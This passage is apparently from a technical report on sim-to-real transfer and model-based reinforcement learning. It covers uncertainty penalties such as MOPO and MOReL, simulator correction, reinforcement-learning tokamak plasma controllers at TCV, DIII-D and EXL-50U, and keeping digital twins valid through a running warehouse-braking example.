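*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) gave early evidence that a more detailed simulator isn't always more useful to an optimizer. In its experiments, a Baxter robot held a tool loosely in its gripper and had to swing it to a chosen angle by moving its arm and adjusting its grip. The task depends on friction between the fingers and the tool, which is hard to model.

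Researchers wrote a simple simulator for a Baxter robot that treated its arm and the tool it held as two connected rods. They varied the estimated friction by 10% and added random delays and errors of up to 10% to the robot's actions, because a real Baxter doesn't respond instantly or precisely. In 30 trials with each tool, policies trained this way succeeded about 93% of the time with the tool the researchers had modeled and 83% with a different one. Policies trained in V-REP, a much more detailed simulator, swung the tool in random directions or dropped it.

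Antonova and Cruciani blame V-REP's oversimplified model of how the robot carries out commands. This is plausible, but the two simulators differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that overall detail is a poor basis for choosing a simulator for training. Antonova and Cruciani advise builders to let users switch parts of a simulator on and off, and to model what happens between choosing an action and the action taking effect. In medicine, for example, a patient may not take a prescribed drug.

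Researchers later used neural networks to model this step for legged robots. In a well-known 2019 project, a network learned to model the motors of ANYmal, the family of four-legged robots that includes Singh's test robot. Such networks usually need accurate torque measurements, but Kovalev's method does not.

### Making uncertain regions unattractive

A team that can't correct the model can discourage the policy from going where the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

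$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model is for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough to cover the loss of future reward that such an error could cause. Then the penalty takes away at least as much as the model's errors add, so a policy's penalized score in the model is never higher than its real score.

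The full guarantee can require a very large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a mistaken prediction could lose up to 100 points of future reward, and the theory sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 99. Even where $u$ is only 0.01, the penalty is 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. Teams can choose a smaller penalty by trial and error, but they then give up the guarantee.

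Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a stopping state instead. They divide all combinations of state and action into known ones, where they can guarantee that the model's error is small, and unknown ones. The transition model then becomes

$$\hat P_p(\cdot\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s=\text{HALT},\\ \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

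A policy that enters HALT stays there and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every later step. If $\kappa$ is at least as large as the worst ordinary penalty, a policy can't gain by entering HALT to avoid later penalties, as it could if HALT ended the run.

The possible loss in performance depends on how soon the best real policy would enter untested conditions. If it would do so after $N$ steps, the possible loss is proportional to $\gamma^N$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.90 after 10 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The method therefore suits a team that wants to improve on recorded behavior without departing far from it, but it is a poor choice if the only large improvement is at untested speeds.

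MOPO's penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar conditions, whereas HALT forbids even one risky step. The choice between them should depend on how bad a single mistake would be. HALT also doesn't require a learned estimate of uncertainty. For the brake model, the planners could treat a stop as known only if it satisfies the engineers' contract.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

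Both guarantees rely on knowing where the model is wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues assume a reliable error estimate in their proofs but use rules of thumb to estimate the error in their experiments. Many teams train several networks and use the networks' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) did this for the learned simulator that Singh later audited.

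Singh found that over 100 predicted steps, the disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, where 1 is perfect. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correctly sized estimate. A penalty can still use the ranking, because the team can increase $\lambda$ to compensate for estimates that are consistently too small. But a fixed limit such as "stop if the expected error exceeds 3 cm" would let through far too many bad predictions.

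Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't help where all the networks give the same wrong answer, because the estimated uncertainty there is close to zero. Narrow data make this more likely. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a group of networks for estimating future reward became overconfident outside its data when those data came from narrow, expert behavior. Recordings from a well-run warehouse would be similarly narrow.

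A penalty can also be too strong. Dai and colleagues varied its weight while training policies inside their learned model for the two-legged robot. In a separate set of simulated tests, they got these success rates:

| Penalty weight | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 60.4% |

The policy exploited uncertain regions when there was no penalty and explored too little to improve when the penalty was too large. No single penalty can be right for every model, so the team needs a reference in which to test the policies trained with different penalties.

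Another defense is to limit how far ahead the model predicts. With the middle penalty, Dai and colleagues got the best results from predicted runs of 100 steps, or two seconds. Success on the slippery floor was 93.6% with these runs, 86.6% with runs of 10 steps, and 12.6% with runs of 1,000 steps. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead cuts a run short when the networks' predictions differ too much. Without this cutoff, its method produced a policy that did worse than the one it was supposed to improve.

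### Correcting the simulator with real data

If the simulator lacks an important effect, a team can train a network to predict the difference between the simulator's output and reality:

$$s_{t+1}\approx f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+g(s_t,a_t),$$

where $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the builders' simulator and $g$ the learned correction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe corrections of this kind for the air forces on a fast drone and for a soft robotic arm. Some teams correct the action that goes into the simulator instead of the state that comes out. Either way, the team keeps the builders' physics and has to learn only what it misses. But $g$ is reliable only near its data, so a correction learned from stops at 2 m/s might make the prediction at 4 m/s worse.

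Dai and colleagues went further and replaced the simulator with a learned model. They first trained the model on simulated walking. Then they ran 20 policies on the real robot for about 30 minutes per condition, updated the model with the recordings, and improved the walking policy entirely inside the model. The original policy, trained with the narrow ranges, had failed all five real trials with the heavy load and all five on an oiled surface. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. The exact success rates are very uncertain with only five trials per condition, and the researchers report no hardware trials of the other methods they compared.

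The variety of policies seems to have been essential. A model trained on recordings of a single good policy predicted stable walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the physics simulator. When the researchers kept the data fixed at 40,000 steps and varied how many policies it came from, the final policy scored 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. A team that asks a plant for more data may therefore gain little from another year of normal operating data. The team needs the builders' permission to run several imperfect policies, and their advice on which are safe.

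Updating a learned model with new data can also make it worse for training policies, even when its predictions improve. Singh made 18 copies of the released model for the four-legged robot and trained each a little more on data from the test physics. All 18 then predicted that physics better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. Twenty extra training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. The two studies used different robots, models and data, so they don't show why one update helped and the other did harm.

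### Learning from real and simulated data together

When the real system is available for short periods, the simplest approach is to combine real and simulated experience in one training set. The plentiful simulated data reduce random error but also bias the policy toward the simulator's errors.

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator without this pull. A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that tends to vary with the one being estimated. The method for estimating a policy's real success rate from many simulated runs and a few real ones also uses one. An overly optimistic simulator gives scores that are too high both on the runs that match the real ones and on the full set, so the error cancels on average. The planners use the simulator only to judge whether their real runs were typical.

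Hemo and colleagues apply the same correction during training. Their program learns a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. It improves the function by comparing $Q(s,a)$ with the reward actually received plus the discounted value of the next state. The difference between the two is an error $\delta$, and training minimizes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\delta_{\text{real}}^2-c\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\big[w\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\big].$$

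For every real step, the program resets the simulator to the same state, takes the same action and calculates the error $\delta_{\text{sim}}$ from the simulated result. It subtracts $\delta_{\text{sim}}$ from the error on the real step, then adds back the average simulated error from a large simulated dataset. The weight $w$ adjusts that dataset to match how often each situation occurs in the real data. The two simulated terms cancel on average, which leaves the error on real data as the target.

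A bad simulator therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't change the learning objective. The program sets $c$ according to how closely the real and simulated errors vary together, so it relies less on an uninformative simulator. The proof assumes exact weights, but in practice a second network estimates $w$, which can reintroduce some bias.

The experiments used a physics simulator with standard settings as the real system and a version with altered settings as the imperfect simulator. In estimating values for a humanoid, plain mixing was more accurate with the least real data, but the new method became more accurate after about 2,000 real samples. In training policies on two walking tasks, the two methods did about equally well when the simulator was slightly or moderately wrong, but the new method was clearly better when the simulator was very wrong. A team with very little real data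 and a fairly good simulator may therefore be better off with plain mixing.

The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state the real system has visited. Builders can often provide this for a robot whose joint positions and speeds fully describe its state. If nobody measures brake temperature, the warehouse planners can't use the method directly, because they don't know what temperature to set in the simulator.

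### What the policy's own data can't reveal

All the methods that use real data depend on which actions somebody tried. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulator that was fitted to past data and may no longer match the system. A common response, repeatedly refitting the simulator with data from the policy in use, can fail to correct it. If a store orders 20 items and sells out, its records don't show whether it could have sold 30. Refitting can therefore leave the simulator wrong about larger orders indefinitely, and the store will keep ordering 20.

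The same thing could happen in the warehouse. If the planners limit the vehicles to 2 m/s and the company later lays a floor with better grip, the company will see the improvement only if it also affects stops from 2 m/s. The company may not find out whether 4 m/s has become safe until a vehicle tries that speed.

Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies: leaving the simulator alone, refitting it on data from the current policy, trying other actions across the whole system, and running a randomized experiment on a few units for a fixed period. They prove that no strategy beats leaving the simulator alone if nothing has changed since it was fitted. They also prove that detecting a hidden change always risks worse results, because it requires trying actions that the simulator predicts will do worse, and the prediction may be right.

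The best choice therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much has changed. In simulations of a fleet of vending machines, no strategy gained more than a few percent when wrong orders cost little. When wrong orders were expensive, refitting from ordinary data did best if demand had shifted at only a few machines. If it had shifted at many, experiments did best in most cases, but a method that explored continuously did better when demand changed most slowly.

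## A complete case: fusion controllers trained on a physicists' simulator

Policies trained entirely in simulation have controlled the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center, part of the university EPFL in Lausanne. The center supplied the simulator, FGE, and the AI company DeepMind trained the policies. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes what the simulator omits and how the experiments went, so readers can follow the handoff from simulator to hardware.

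### The plasma and its controller

A tokamak's magnets must keep the hot plasma off the vessel walls. Physicists also want the plasma to carry a particular electric current and take a particular shape, because the shape affects how well it keeps its heat and where its exhaust goes. TCV's controller sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, and it has to infer the plasma's shape from 92 magnetic and electrical measurements. Tall, narrow plasmas keep their heat better but are unstable, because any small vertical movement grows unless the coils counter it. In one TCV experiment, an uncorrected displacement would have doubled in about half a millisecond.

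Engineers usually combine several controllers with a program that estimates the plasma's shape in real time, and they have to redo much of this work for each new shape. DeepMind used a single neural network instead. A physicist specifies the desired current and shape, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that produces them. Records of past experiments contain little or nothing about new shapes, so the search relied on FGE.

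Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. The discount factor was 0.99, which at 10,000 steps a second gives an effective horizon of 10 milliseconds. The policy also received new measurements at every step and could adjust its actions in response. The short horizon and the feedback both limit the harm that small simulator errors can do, so this was a favorable case for a handoff.

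### What FGE leaves out

FGE calculates how currents change in the coils and the vessel, and it finds the plasma shape for which magnetic force balances pressure. It doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, its users supply a few numbers that describe the interior. The project handled each omission separately:

| Missing from FGE's physics | What the project did in training |
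|---|---|
| The spread of heat and current inside the plasma | Varied the pressure and how strongly the current concentrates at the center |
| The plasma's true electrical resistance | Varied the resistance |
| Delay and noise in the sensors | Added a delay and random noise, both estimated from TCV data |
| The response of the power supplies | Added a delay and a voltage error estimated from data, plus an error that changed from run to run |
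| Power supplies that stick near zero current | Made currents near zero unattractive |
| Conditions that FGE represents poorly | Penalized them or ended the run |

The first two rows describe domain randomization, with ranges taken from TCV experiments. The program drew new values at the start of each simulated run and hid them from the policy, because nobody can measure them directly on the real machine. A policy that received the resistance in simulation might have learned to depend on it.

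The delays matter because the plasma moves fast. If a displacement doubles every half millisecond, a measurement that arrives half a millisecond late shows only half the present displacement. A policy trained without that delay would respond too weakly.

The policy network also had no memory of earlier measurements. Degrave and colleagues suggest that memory could remove some small, persistent errors, but warn that it might also lead the network to adapt too closely to the simulator's dynamics and then fail on TCV.

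The simulator changed during the project. For an experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel, the researchers used an equation for the plasma current that suits steady conditions. In the single-plasma experiments, they replaced it with one that better describes rapid changes. A team that had received only a finished program would have found it difficult to make this change.

### Learned-region avoidance

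Degrave and colleagues knew that FGE is inaccurate in some conditions, and they kept the policies away from those conditions with a method they call *learned-region avoidance*. Rewards discourage the policies from entering these conditions, and stopping conditions end any simulated run that reaches them. A stopped run receives a large negative reward, so a policy can't gain by ending a run early. The same stopping conditions enforce the machine's own limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

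MOReL's HALT state works similarly, but MOReL uses the recorded data to determine which conditions count as unknown. On TCV, people made that decision, so the method depends on what the builders know about their simulator's weaknesses.

The power supplies show how little work the method can take. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage, the supply can stick and deliver no current for some time. The researchers used the reward to discourage currents near zero instead of adding this fault to the simulator. The policy learned to avoid the fault by applying more voltage whenever a current changed direction. The warehouse planners could treat brake heat the same way. If the engineers tell them that frequent hard stops make the brakes unpredictable, they can penalize such stops without waiting for a model of brake temperature. The penalty would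 also discourage some stops that the brakes could have handled.

The rewards and stopping conditions exist only in training, and nothing in the finished policy enforces them. Degrave and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their controllers will avoid a *disruption*, a sudden loss of control in which the plasma collapses. For tokamaks that can't tolerate one, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown.

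### Results on TCV

In the basic test, the policy took over from a conventional controller and raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA). It stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm vertically and gave it an *X-point*. This is a point where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and exhaust flows from it to the wall. The policy then reversed these changes and lowered the current. It had never trained on the real machine, but its typical errors were 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in shape. The researchers considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable. Other policies produced more unusual shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of its test.

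The policy probably met the 2 cm goal for shape, but the measurement isn't precise enough to establish the reported error of 0.75 cm. The researchers calculated the boundary afterward with a program whose results typically agree with a boundary drawn from images to within about 1 cm. The program also assumes the same balance of forces as FGE, so a fault in that assumption could affect both.

The researchers trained one policy only to hold the plasma's position and current. It did this by making the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability, and the shortcut also worked on the real plasma. An optimizer should find such shortcuts when its model is good, but a shortcut that exploited an error in the simulator would have looked just as effective in simulation.

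### A person who knew both sides

The paper's source for FGE is Francesco Carpanese's 2021 doctoral thesis at EPFL. Carpanese is also a co-author of the paper, listed at both DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center. The optimizing team therefore had his knowledge of the simulator as well as the files.

The paper doesn't identify who contributed which precaution, so nobody can measure how much this helped. But a specialist in reinforcement learning probably wouldn't know that TCV's power supplies stick, or which values of plasma resistance are realistic. Someone had to volunteer those facts or be available to answer questions about them.

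### A better simulated score and a worse discharge

Tracey, Michi and colleagues at the same two institutions continued the work in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), trying to make the policies more accurate and faster to train. In one experiment, the policy only had to hold a simple shape for a second. They compared an earlier policy with one from an improved training program and another from the improved program with a stricter reward for accuracy. They tested each policy in one *discharge*, a single run of the machine.

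| Policy | Shape error in FGE | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Improved training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Improved training and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation, but the policy trained with it had a 24% larger error on the machine. If the difference is real, FGE ranked the two better policies in the wrong order. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, though, so the difference could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suspect the cause was the plasma's resistance, which was near the edge of the range used in training. The stricter policy may have performed worse at unusual values. Its error was small at first and grew during the discharge, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

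The stricter reward worked better in a harder experiment with two X-points close together. The error in their positions fell from 3.66 cm in an earlier TCV discharge to 1.74 cm. But the controller lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over, and the 1.74 cm figure covers only the period before that. Tracey and colleagues concluded that further gains in simulation would soon matter less than the gap between simulation and hardware.

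They also altered the simulator. FGE took about two seconds to calculate a typical step in training, partly because a learning policy's random actions pushed the plasma toward barely plausible states. A one-second discharge has 10,000 steps, so simulating it took about five hours. The researchers let FGE's equation solver stop at an error of 0.0001 instead of 0.00000001, which made training two to three times faster. They report no significant effect on control in simulation. An optimizing team will often want to make such a change, and the simulator's builders are well placed to say where a looser solver might give misleading results.

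Researchers still use FGE to test controllers before running them on TCV, as *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) did with a different kind of neural controller.

### Pressure, wiring and sensors at DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They trained their policies in NSFsim, a simulator that models the heat flow FGE leaves out. But when they trained their first set of controllers, the simulation had no external heating, so each plasma started at a random temperature and then cooled. The policies therefore trained mostly at low pressure. On the real machine, their errors grew as heating raised the pressure, and in one discharge the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

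For a second set of controllers, they took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant during each run. This is less realistic than letting the plasma evolve, but it exposed the controllers to high pressure throughout training. Their errors did not grow with pressure in the conditions tested. The second set also learned from more varied starting states, so the new treatment of pressure may not fully explain this result.

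The policies also depended on the machine's wiring. Operators at DIII-D use a patch panel to connect coils to power supplies, and they may change the connections to get a different plasma shape. Subbotin and colleagues trained each controller for one arrangement. This assumption is easy to write down and check before a discharge, but a controller used with the wrong wiring could send a command meant for one circuit to another.

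A later controller exposed an assumption that is much harder to see. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a policy in NSFsim, tested it in a separate simulator, GSevolve, and then ran it on DIII-D. In one discharge, the X-point position error was 1.0 cm in NSFsim, 2.8 cm in GSevolve and 6.9 cm on DIII-D.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset. The offset doesn't affect the usual controller, because that controller relies on a program that estimates the plasma's shape, and engineers have calibrated the program to correct for the offset. The learned policy bypasses the program and reads the raw sensors. If they are right, it therefore lost a correction that the machine's operators had no reason to think about. The same could happen in the warehouse if the old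 controller subtracts 5 cm from every reading of a badly mounted sensor and the new policy reads the sensor directly.

Testing on a second simulator couldn't reveal the offset, because neither simulator included it. The two simulators also overlap, since both calculate the same balance of forces and Subbotin and colleagues had copied GSevolve's model of the devices that regulate coil voltage into their training environment.

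In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) later configured NSFsim for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, to help physicists plan how to start a discharge. Their policy formed the desired type of plasma in 86% of 1,024 simulated cases and held it to the end in 58%. They propose using such results to map what the machine can do. The map's accuracy depends on the simulator's, and they state that they assume the simulator has been verified. The validation study they cite concerns DIII-D, a different tokamak. They haven't run the policy on EAST, so they lack the comparison with the real machine that the TCV project made.

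### A policy outside its part of the discharge

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to control only the plasma's height in EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. The researchers built their simulator from records of real discharges and updated its equations every 10 milliseconds of simulated time.

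To match the records, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another, and add noise. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in the second case tended to swing widely or escape, although the real one had not. They attribute the factor to a mismatch in the measurements. That may be right, but a factor chosen to make the curves agree can also hide a different error, as the false friction estimate did in Dai and colleagues' tests of a two-legged robot. Shi and colleagues used FGE as the reference for their surrogates of the same machine. They found that FGE followed the main trends of a real discharge, but warned against treating it as an exact digital twin.

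The policy kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, the researchers compared 100 milliseconds of conventional control with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimeters with either controller, and the policy used less voltage every time.

In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while the plasma current was falling. The plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues mark this period as a mismatch between model and machine and exclude it from their comparison of the seven discharges. They propose more robust training or a model that adapts during the discharge. A simpler precaution would be to include the plasma current in the policy's contract and return control to the conventional controller when the current starts to fall.

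### A model learned from old discharges

Some plasma behavior has no trusted simulator. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its center, which affects its stability. They trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past discharges from the DIII-D tokamak and used them as the simulator.

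In simulation, the policy followed its targets well. In the real discharge that Sonker and colleagues report, it responded sensibly to each new target but consistently missed it. They mainly blame the inputs. The networks had learned from smooth estimates of the plasma's state calculated after a discharge, but during a discharge the policy had to use noisier estimates from a faster program. The networks also omitted the delays in the response of the heating beams and gas valves, so each action in simulation had a clear and immediate effect. The TCV project had estimated its delays and noise from data and trained with them. The two projects' tasks differ too much to show that this explains TCV's better result, but the delays and the change of inputs would both belong in a handoff record.

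The way they chose the policy is another weakness. They compared 13 learning methods, several of which penalize uncertain predictions, and picked one without a penalty because it had the lowest error. But they measured that error in the same learned networks they had used as its training simulator. A cautious method scores no better on such a test for avoiding the networks' mistakes, so the test can't show whether the penalties would have helped on the real machine.

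### Evidence about the handoff itself

None of these projects compared a careful handoff with a careless one. All of them produced controllers that worked well enough to publish, and a project whose controllers lost the plasma every time might never have led to a paper. Measured delays, realistic ranges and known bad regions may have helped TCV succeed, but its success could also be due to well-understood magnetic equations, a short horizon and a research machine that can survive a failed attempt.

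The simulators' builders also had ties to the optimizing teams. Carpanese connected the two groups at TCV. At DIII-D, five of the six people who wrote the NSFsim validation study also co-wrote the first paper on the learned controllers. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a good written record would be enough for two teams that never meet.

These cases help show where to look for trouble. The suspected causes include a resistance near the edge of its range, an offset in raw sensor readings, too few high-pressure plasmas in training, and inputs that were smoother in training than in use. A more accurate calculation of the magnetic forces would have fixed none of these. Researchers proposed most of these explanations afterward and did not test them. The explanation involving the treatment of pressure at DIII-D has the best support, because the researchers changed that treatment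 and ran the machine again.

Researchers could test this directly by training two policies in the same simulator for the same task. One would use the delays, ranges and bad regions that the machine's physicists supply, and the other only what an outsider could find in the simulator's manual. A discharge on TCV lasts one or two seconds, so the researchers could run each policy enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance.

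## Digital twins: keeping the model current once its advice is followed

TCV barely changes during a discharge, but a warehouse vehicle runs for years. Its tires wear, mechanics replace its brake pads, and the planners' policy determines how hard the brakes work. A brake model that was accurate at the handoff can therefore become inaccurate even if nobody edits it.

### What a twin adds to a simulator

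The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) treats the two-way exchange of data and decisions between a digital twin and its physical system as central. An ordinary simulator doesn't need this exchange. The exchange can be fast, as in controlling a wind farm, or slow, as when engineers update an aircraft engine's twin after each flight to plan maintenance.

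The warehouse company could turn its brake model into a small digital twin. Every night, a program would estimate the friction coefficient $\mu$ from that day's stops, and the vehicles would receive new braking points based on that estimate the next morning.

The committee concluded that engineers must keep verifying and validating a digital twin and estimating its uncertainty for as long as it is in use. Earlier results can become invalid when the physical system changes, somebody replaces a sensor or removes a data source, the builders revise the model, or managers use it for a new kind of decision. The committee did not settle how much of this checking a program can do on its own.

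### How the twin's advice changes the plant

As with any world model, a policy chosen with the twin can take the vehicle into conditions the twin hasn't learned from, such as frequent stops from 4 m/s with hot brakes. New data will make the twin accurate in those conditions, but only after the vehicle has driven that way for a while.

The new data can also make the twin worse at predictions it used to get right. After a few weeks, all the recent stops are fast ones with hot brakes, and a refit to them might put $\mu$ at 0.4. The twin then predicts that a slow stop with cool brakes takes 51 cm instead of 34. If the planners return to slow driving for safety, the vehicle will stop 17 cm short of every line.

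Economists met a general form of this problem decades ago. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected to the use of models fitted to past data to compare government policies. One of the examples concerns inflation and economic output. In a simplified form,

$$y_t = y_t^{\text{normal}} + b\,(i_t - i^{e}),$$

where $y_t$ is output, $i_t$ is inflation, $i^e$ is the inflation people have come to expect, and $b$ is a positive number. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected.

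Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, so people expect 2%. In the years when it reached 3%, output was above normal by $b$. A model fitted to this period would predict that holding inflation at 5% keeps output above normal by $3b$. But if the government held inflation at 5%, people would come to expect 5%, and the gain would disappear. More data from the earlier period would have made the economists more confident in the wrong prediction.

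The general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that a model's parameters depend on the policy in force. In the notation for states and actions used above,

$$s_{t+1}=F\big(s_t,\,a_t,\,\theta(\lambda),\,e_t\big),$$

where $\lambda$ describes the policy, $\theta$ the parameters that govern how the rest of the system behaves, and $e_t$ random shocks. An optimizer that varies $\lambda$ while holding $\theta$ fixed tests each new policy on a system that still behaves as it did under the old one.

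Lucas's argument applies only partly to machines. He was explicit that it concerned real changes in how an economy behaves, not errors in estimating that behavior. Hot brakes expose an estimation error, because the physics stays the same and a model that included temperature would be right under both policies. But hard braking also wears the pads, which does change the vehicle. People react too. If workers wait longer to cross an aisle when the vehicles are faster, the twin's figure for delays at crossings will be wrong under the new policy.

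Lucas proposed estimating how the parameters change with the policy, but he thought this was feasible only for rules that people know and understand. The warehouse planners could announce two or three driving styles, run each for a few weeks, and measure the delays under each.

### Detecting a change

Keeping a digital twin current starts with noticing when its predictions have gone wrong. A fixed alarm limit raises too many false alarms when a program checks often. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a program that checks every second will raise about 86 false alarms a day.

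*OpenTwin* (2026), which describes a twin for mobile phone networks, instead accumulates evidence over many checks. For a single suspected size of change and normally distributed errors, the calculation is

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,e^{\,\delta z_t-\delta^2/2},\qquad E_0=1.$$

Here $z_t$ is how far the latest error lies above its usual average, in standard deviations, and $\delta$ is the suspected shift in that average. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the chance that $E_t$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often the program checks. *OpenTwin* combines several values of $\delta$, since nobody knows the size of a change in advance.

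The brake model's errors have a standard deviation of about 1.5 cm. If friction falls from 0.6 to 0.575, stops from 2 m/s become about 1.5 cm longer, a shift of one standard deviation. With $\delta=1$, the program would typically need about ten stops to detect this shift, although no single stop would look unusual.

An alarm should trigger a new validation before anyone changes the model. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, recommends this and points out that a detected change doesn't establish that the model is inadequate for its decision. For example, an extra 1.5 cm matters little if each stop line has 25 cm of spare room.

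### Finding out what changed

The engineers can learn a lot by repeating one of their original tests. They drive at 2 m/s with cool brakes and measure the stopping distance with a tape as well as with the vehicle's own sensor.

| What they find | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The tape and the sensor both match the original prediction | The new policy has reached conditions the model never covered | Test those conditions and extend the model |
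| The tape and the sensor match each other but not the prediction | The vehicle has changed | Inspect the brakes and tires, then refit |
| Only the tape matches the prediction | The sensor or its data link has changed | Repair it and leave the model alone |
| The twin now gives a different prediction for the same test | A refit or a new version changed the model | Find out why before trusting either version |

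Refitting would reduce the twin's prediction error in nearly all of these cases, so the engineers can't use that improvement to tell the cases apart. In the third case, refitting would match the model to readings from a broken sensor.

### Refitting and testing again

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) automated most of this cycle in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*. Their twin supports *model predictive control*, in which a program uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. They keep two copies of the model, a live one that guides the controller and an idle one for refitting.

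After an alarm, the program collects fresh measurements and refits the idle copy. In one example, it adjusts only 2,670 added parameters and leaves the network's original 187,278 unchanged, which reduces the risk that a small batch of noisy data will degrade what the model had already learned. It then collects a second batch and compares the two copies' errors on it. The idle copy replaces the live one only if its errors are lower by a statistically significant margin. The program then recalibrates the alarm for the new model. If three attempts in a row fail, it can stop the system and request human help.

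A more careful test takes longer, and the controller relies on the outdated model throughout. Chen and colleagues also assume that large changes are rare enough for each update to stay useful for some time. They tested the method on a small artificial system and on a simulated metal-printing process with slowly drifting material properties, but not on a real machine. Predictions improved, and in the printing process the controller followed its target better and broke fewer limits than the alternatives.

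In their comparison of the two copies, the second batch comes from a plant that the old model is still controlling. Once the new model takes over, the controller makes different choices and may enter conditions in which nobody has compared the copies. The engineers therefore need to validate the new model again after the switch, at the new operating point.

They can do some of this safely. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated cooling system based on that of the Frontier supercomputer, describes a plan for reaching real use in three stages: a small hardware testbed, a *shadow mode*, and a gradual rollout. In shadow mode, the new controller computes decisions from live data, but the operators only log them. Shadow mode would show the planners that a new policy brakes later than the current one, but not whether the vehicle would have stopped in time, because the old controller was driving.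 To learn that, they have to raise the speed in small steps and compare each measured stop with the prediction.

### Telling the optimizing team

The effect of refitting a model depends on the controller. Model predictive control uses the new model at once, so any error in it affects the plant immediately. A policy already trained by reinforcement learning doesn't benefit from a better model until somebody retrains it. If the brake engineers correct $\mu$ from 0.6 to 0.5 and tell nobody, the planners may keep running a policy that brakes as if $\mu$ were still 0.6.

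Along with the new version number, the engineers should tell the planners which parameters changed, in what conditions, and since when. The planners can then rerun their saved policies in the new version and retrain those that now overshoot or fall in the ranking. Routes chosen only for their length remain valid. Any savings calculated with the old version need recalculating, because the correction also changes the predicted performance of the driving style used for comparison.

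### What deployments have measured

The National Academies committee repeatedly heard that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of their success. Some of the better evidence comes from heating and cooling systems, because their operators can measure energy use.

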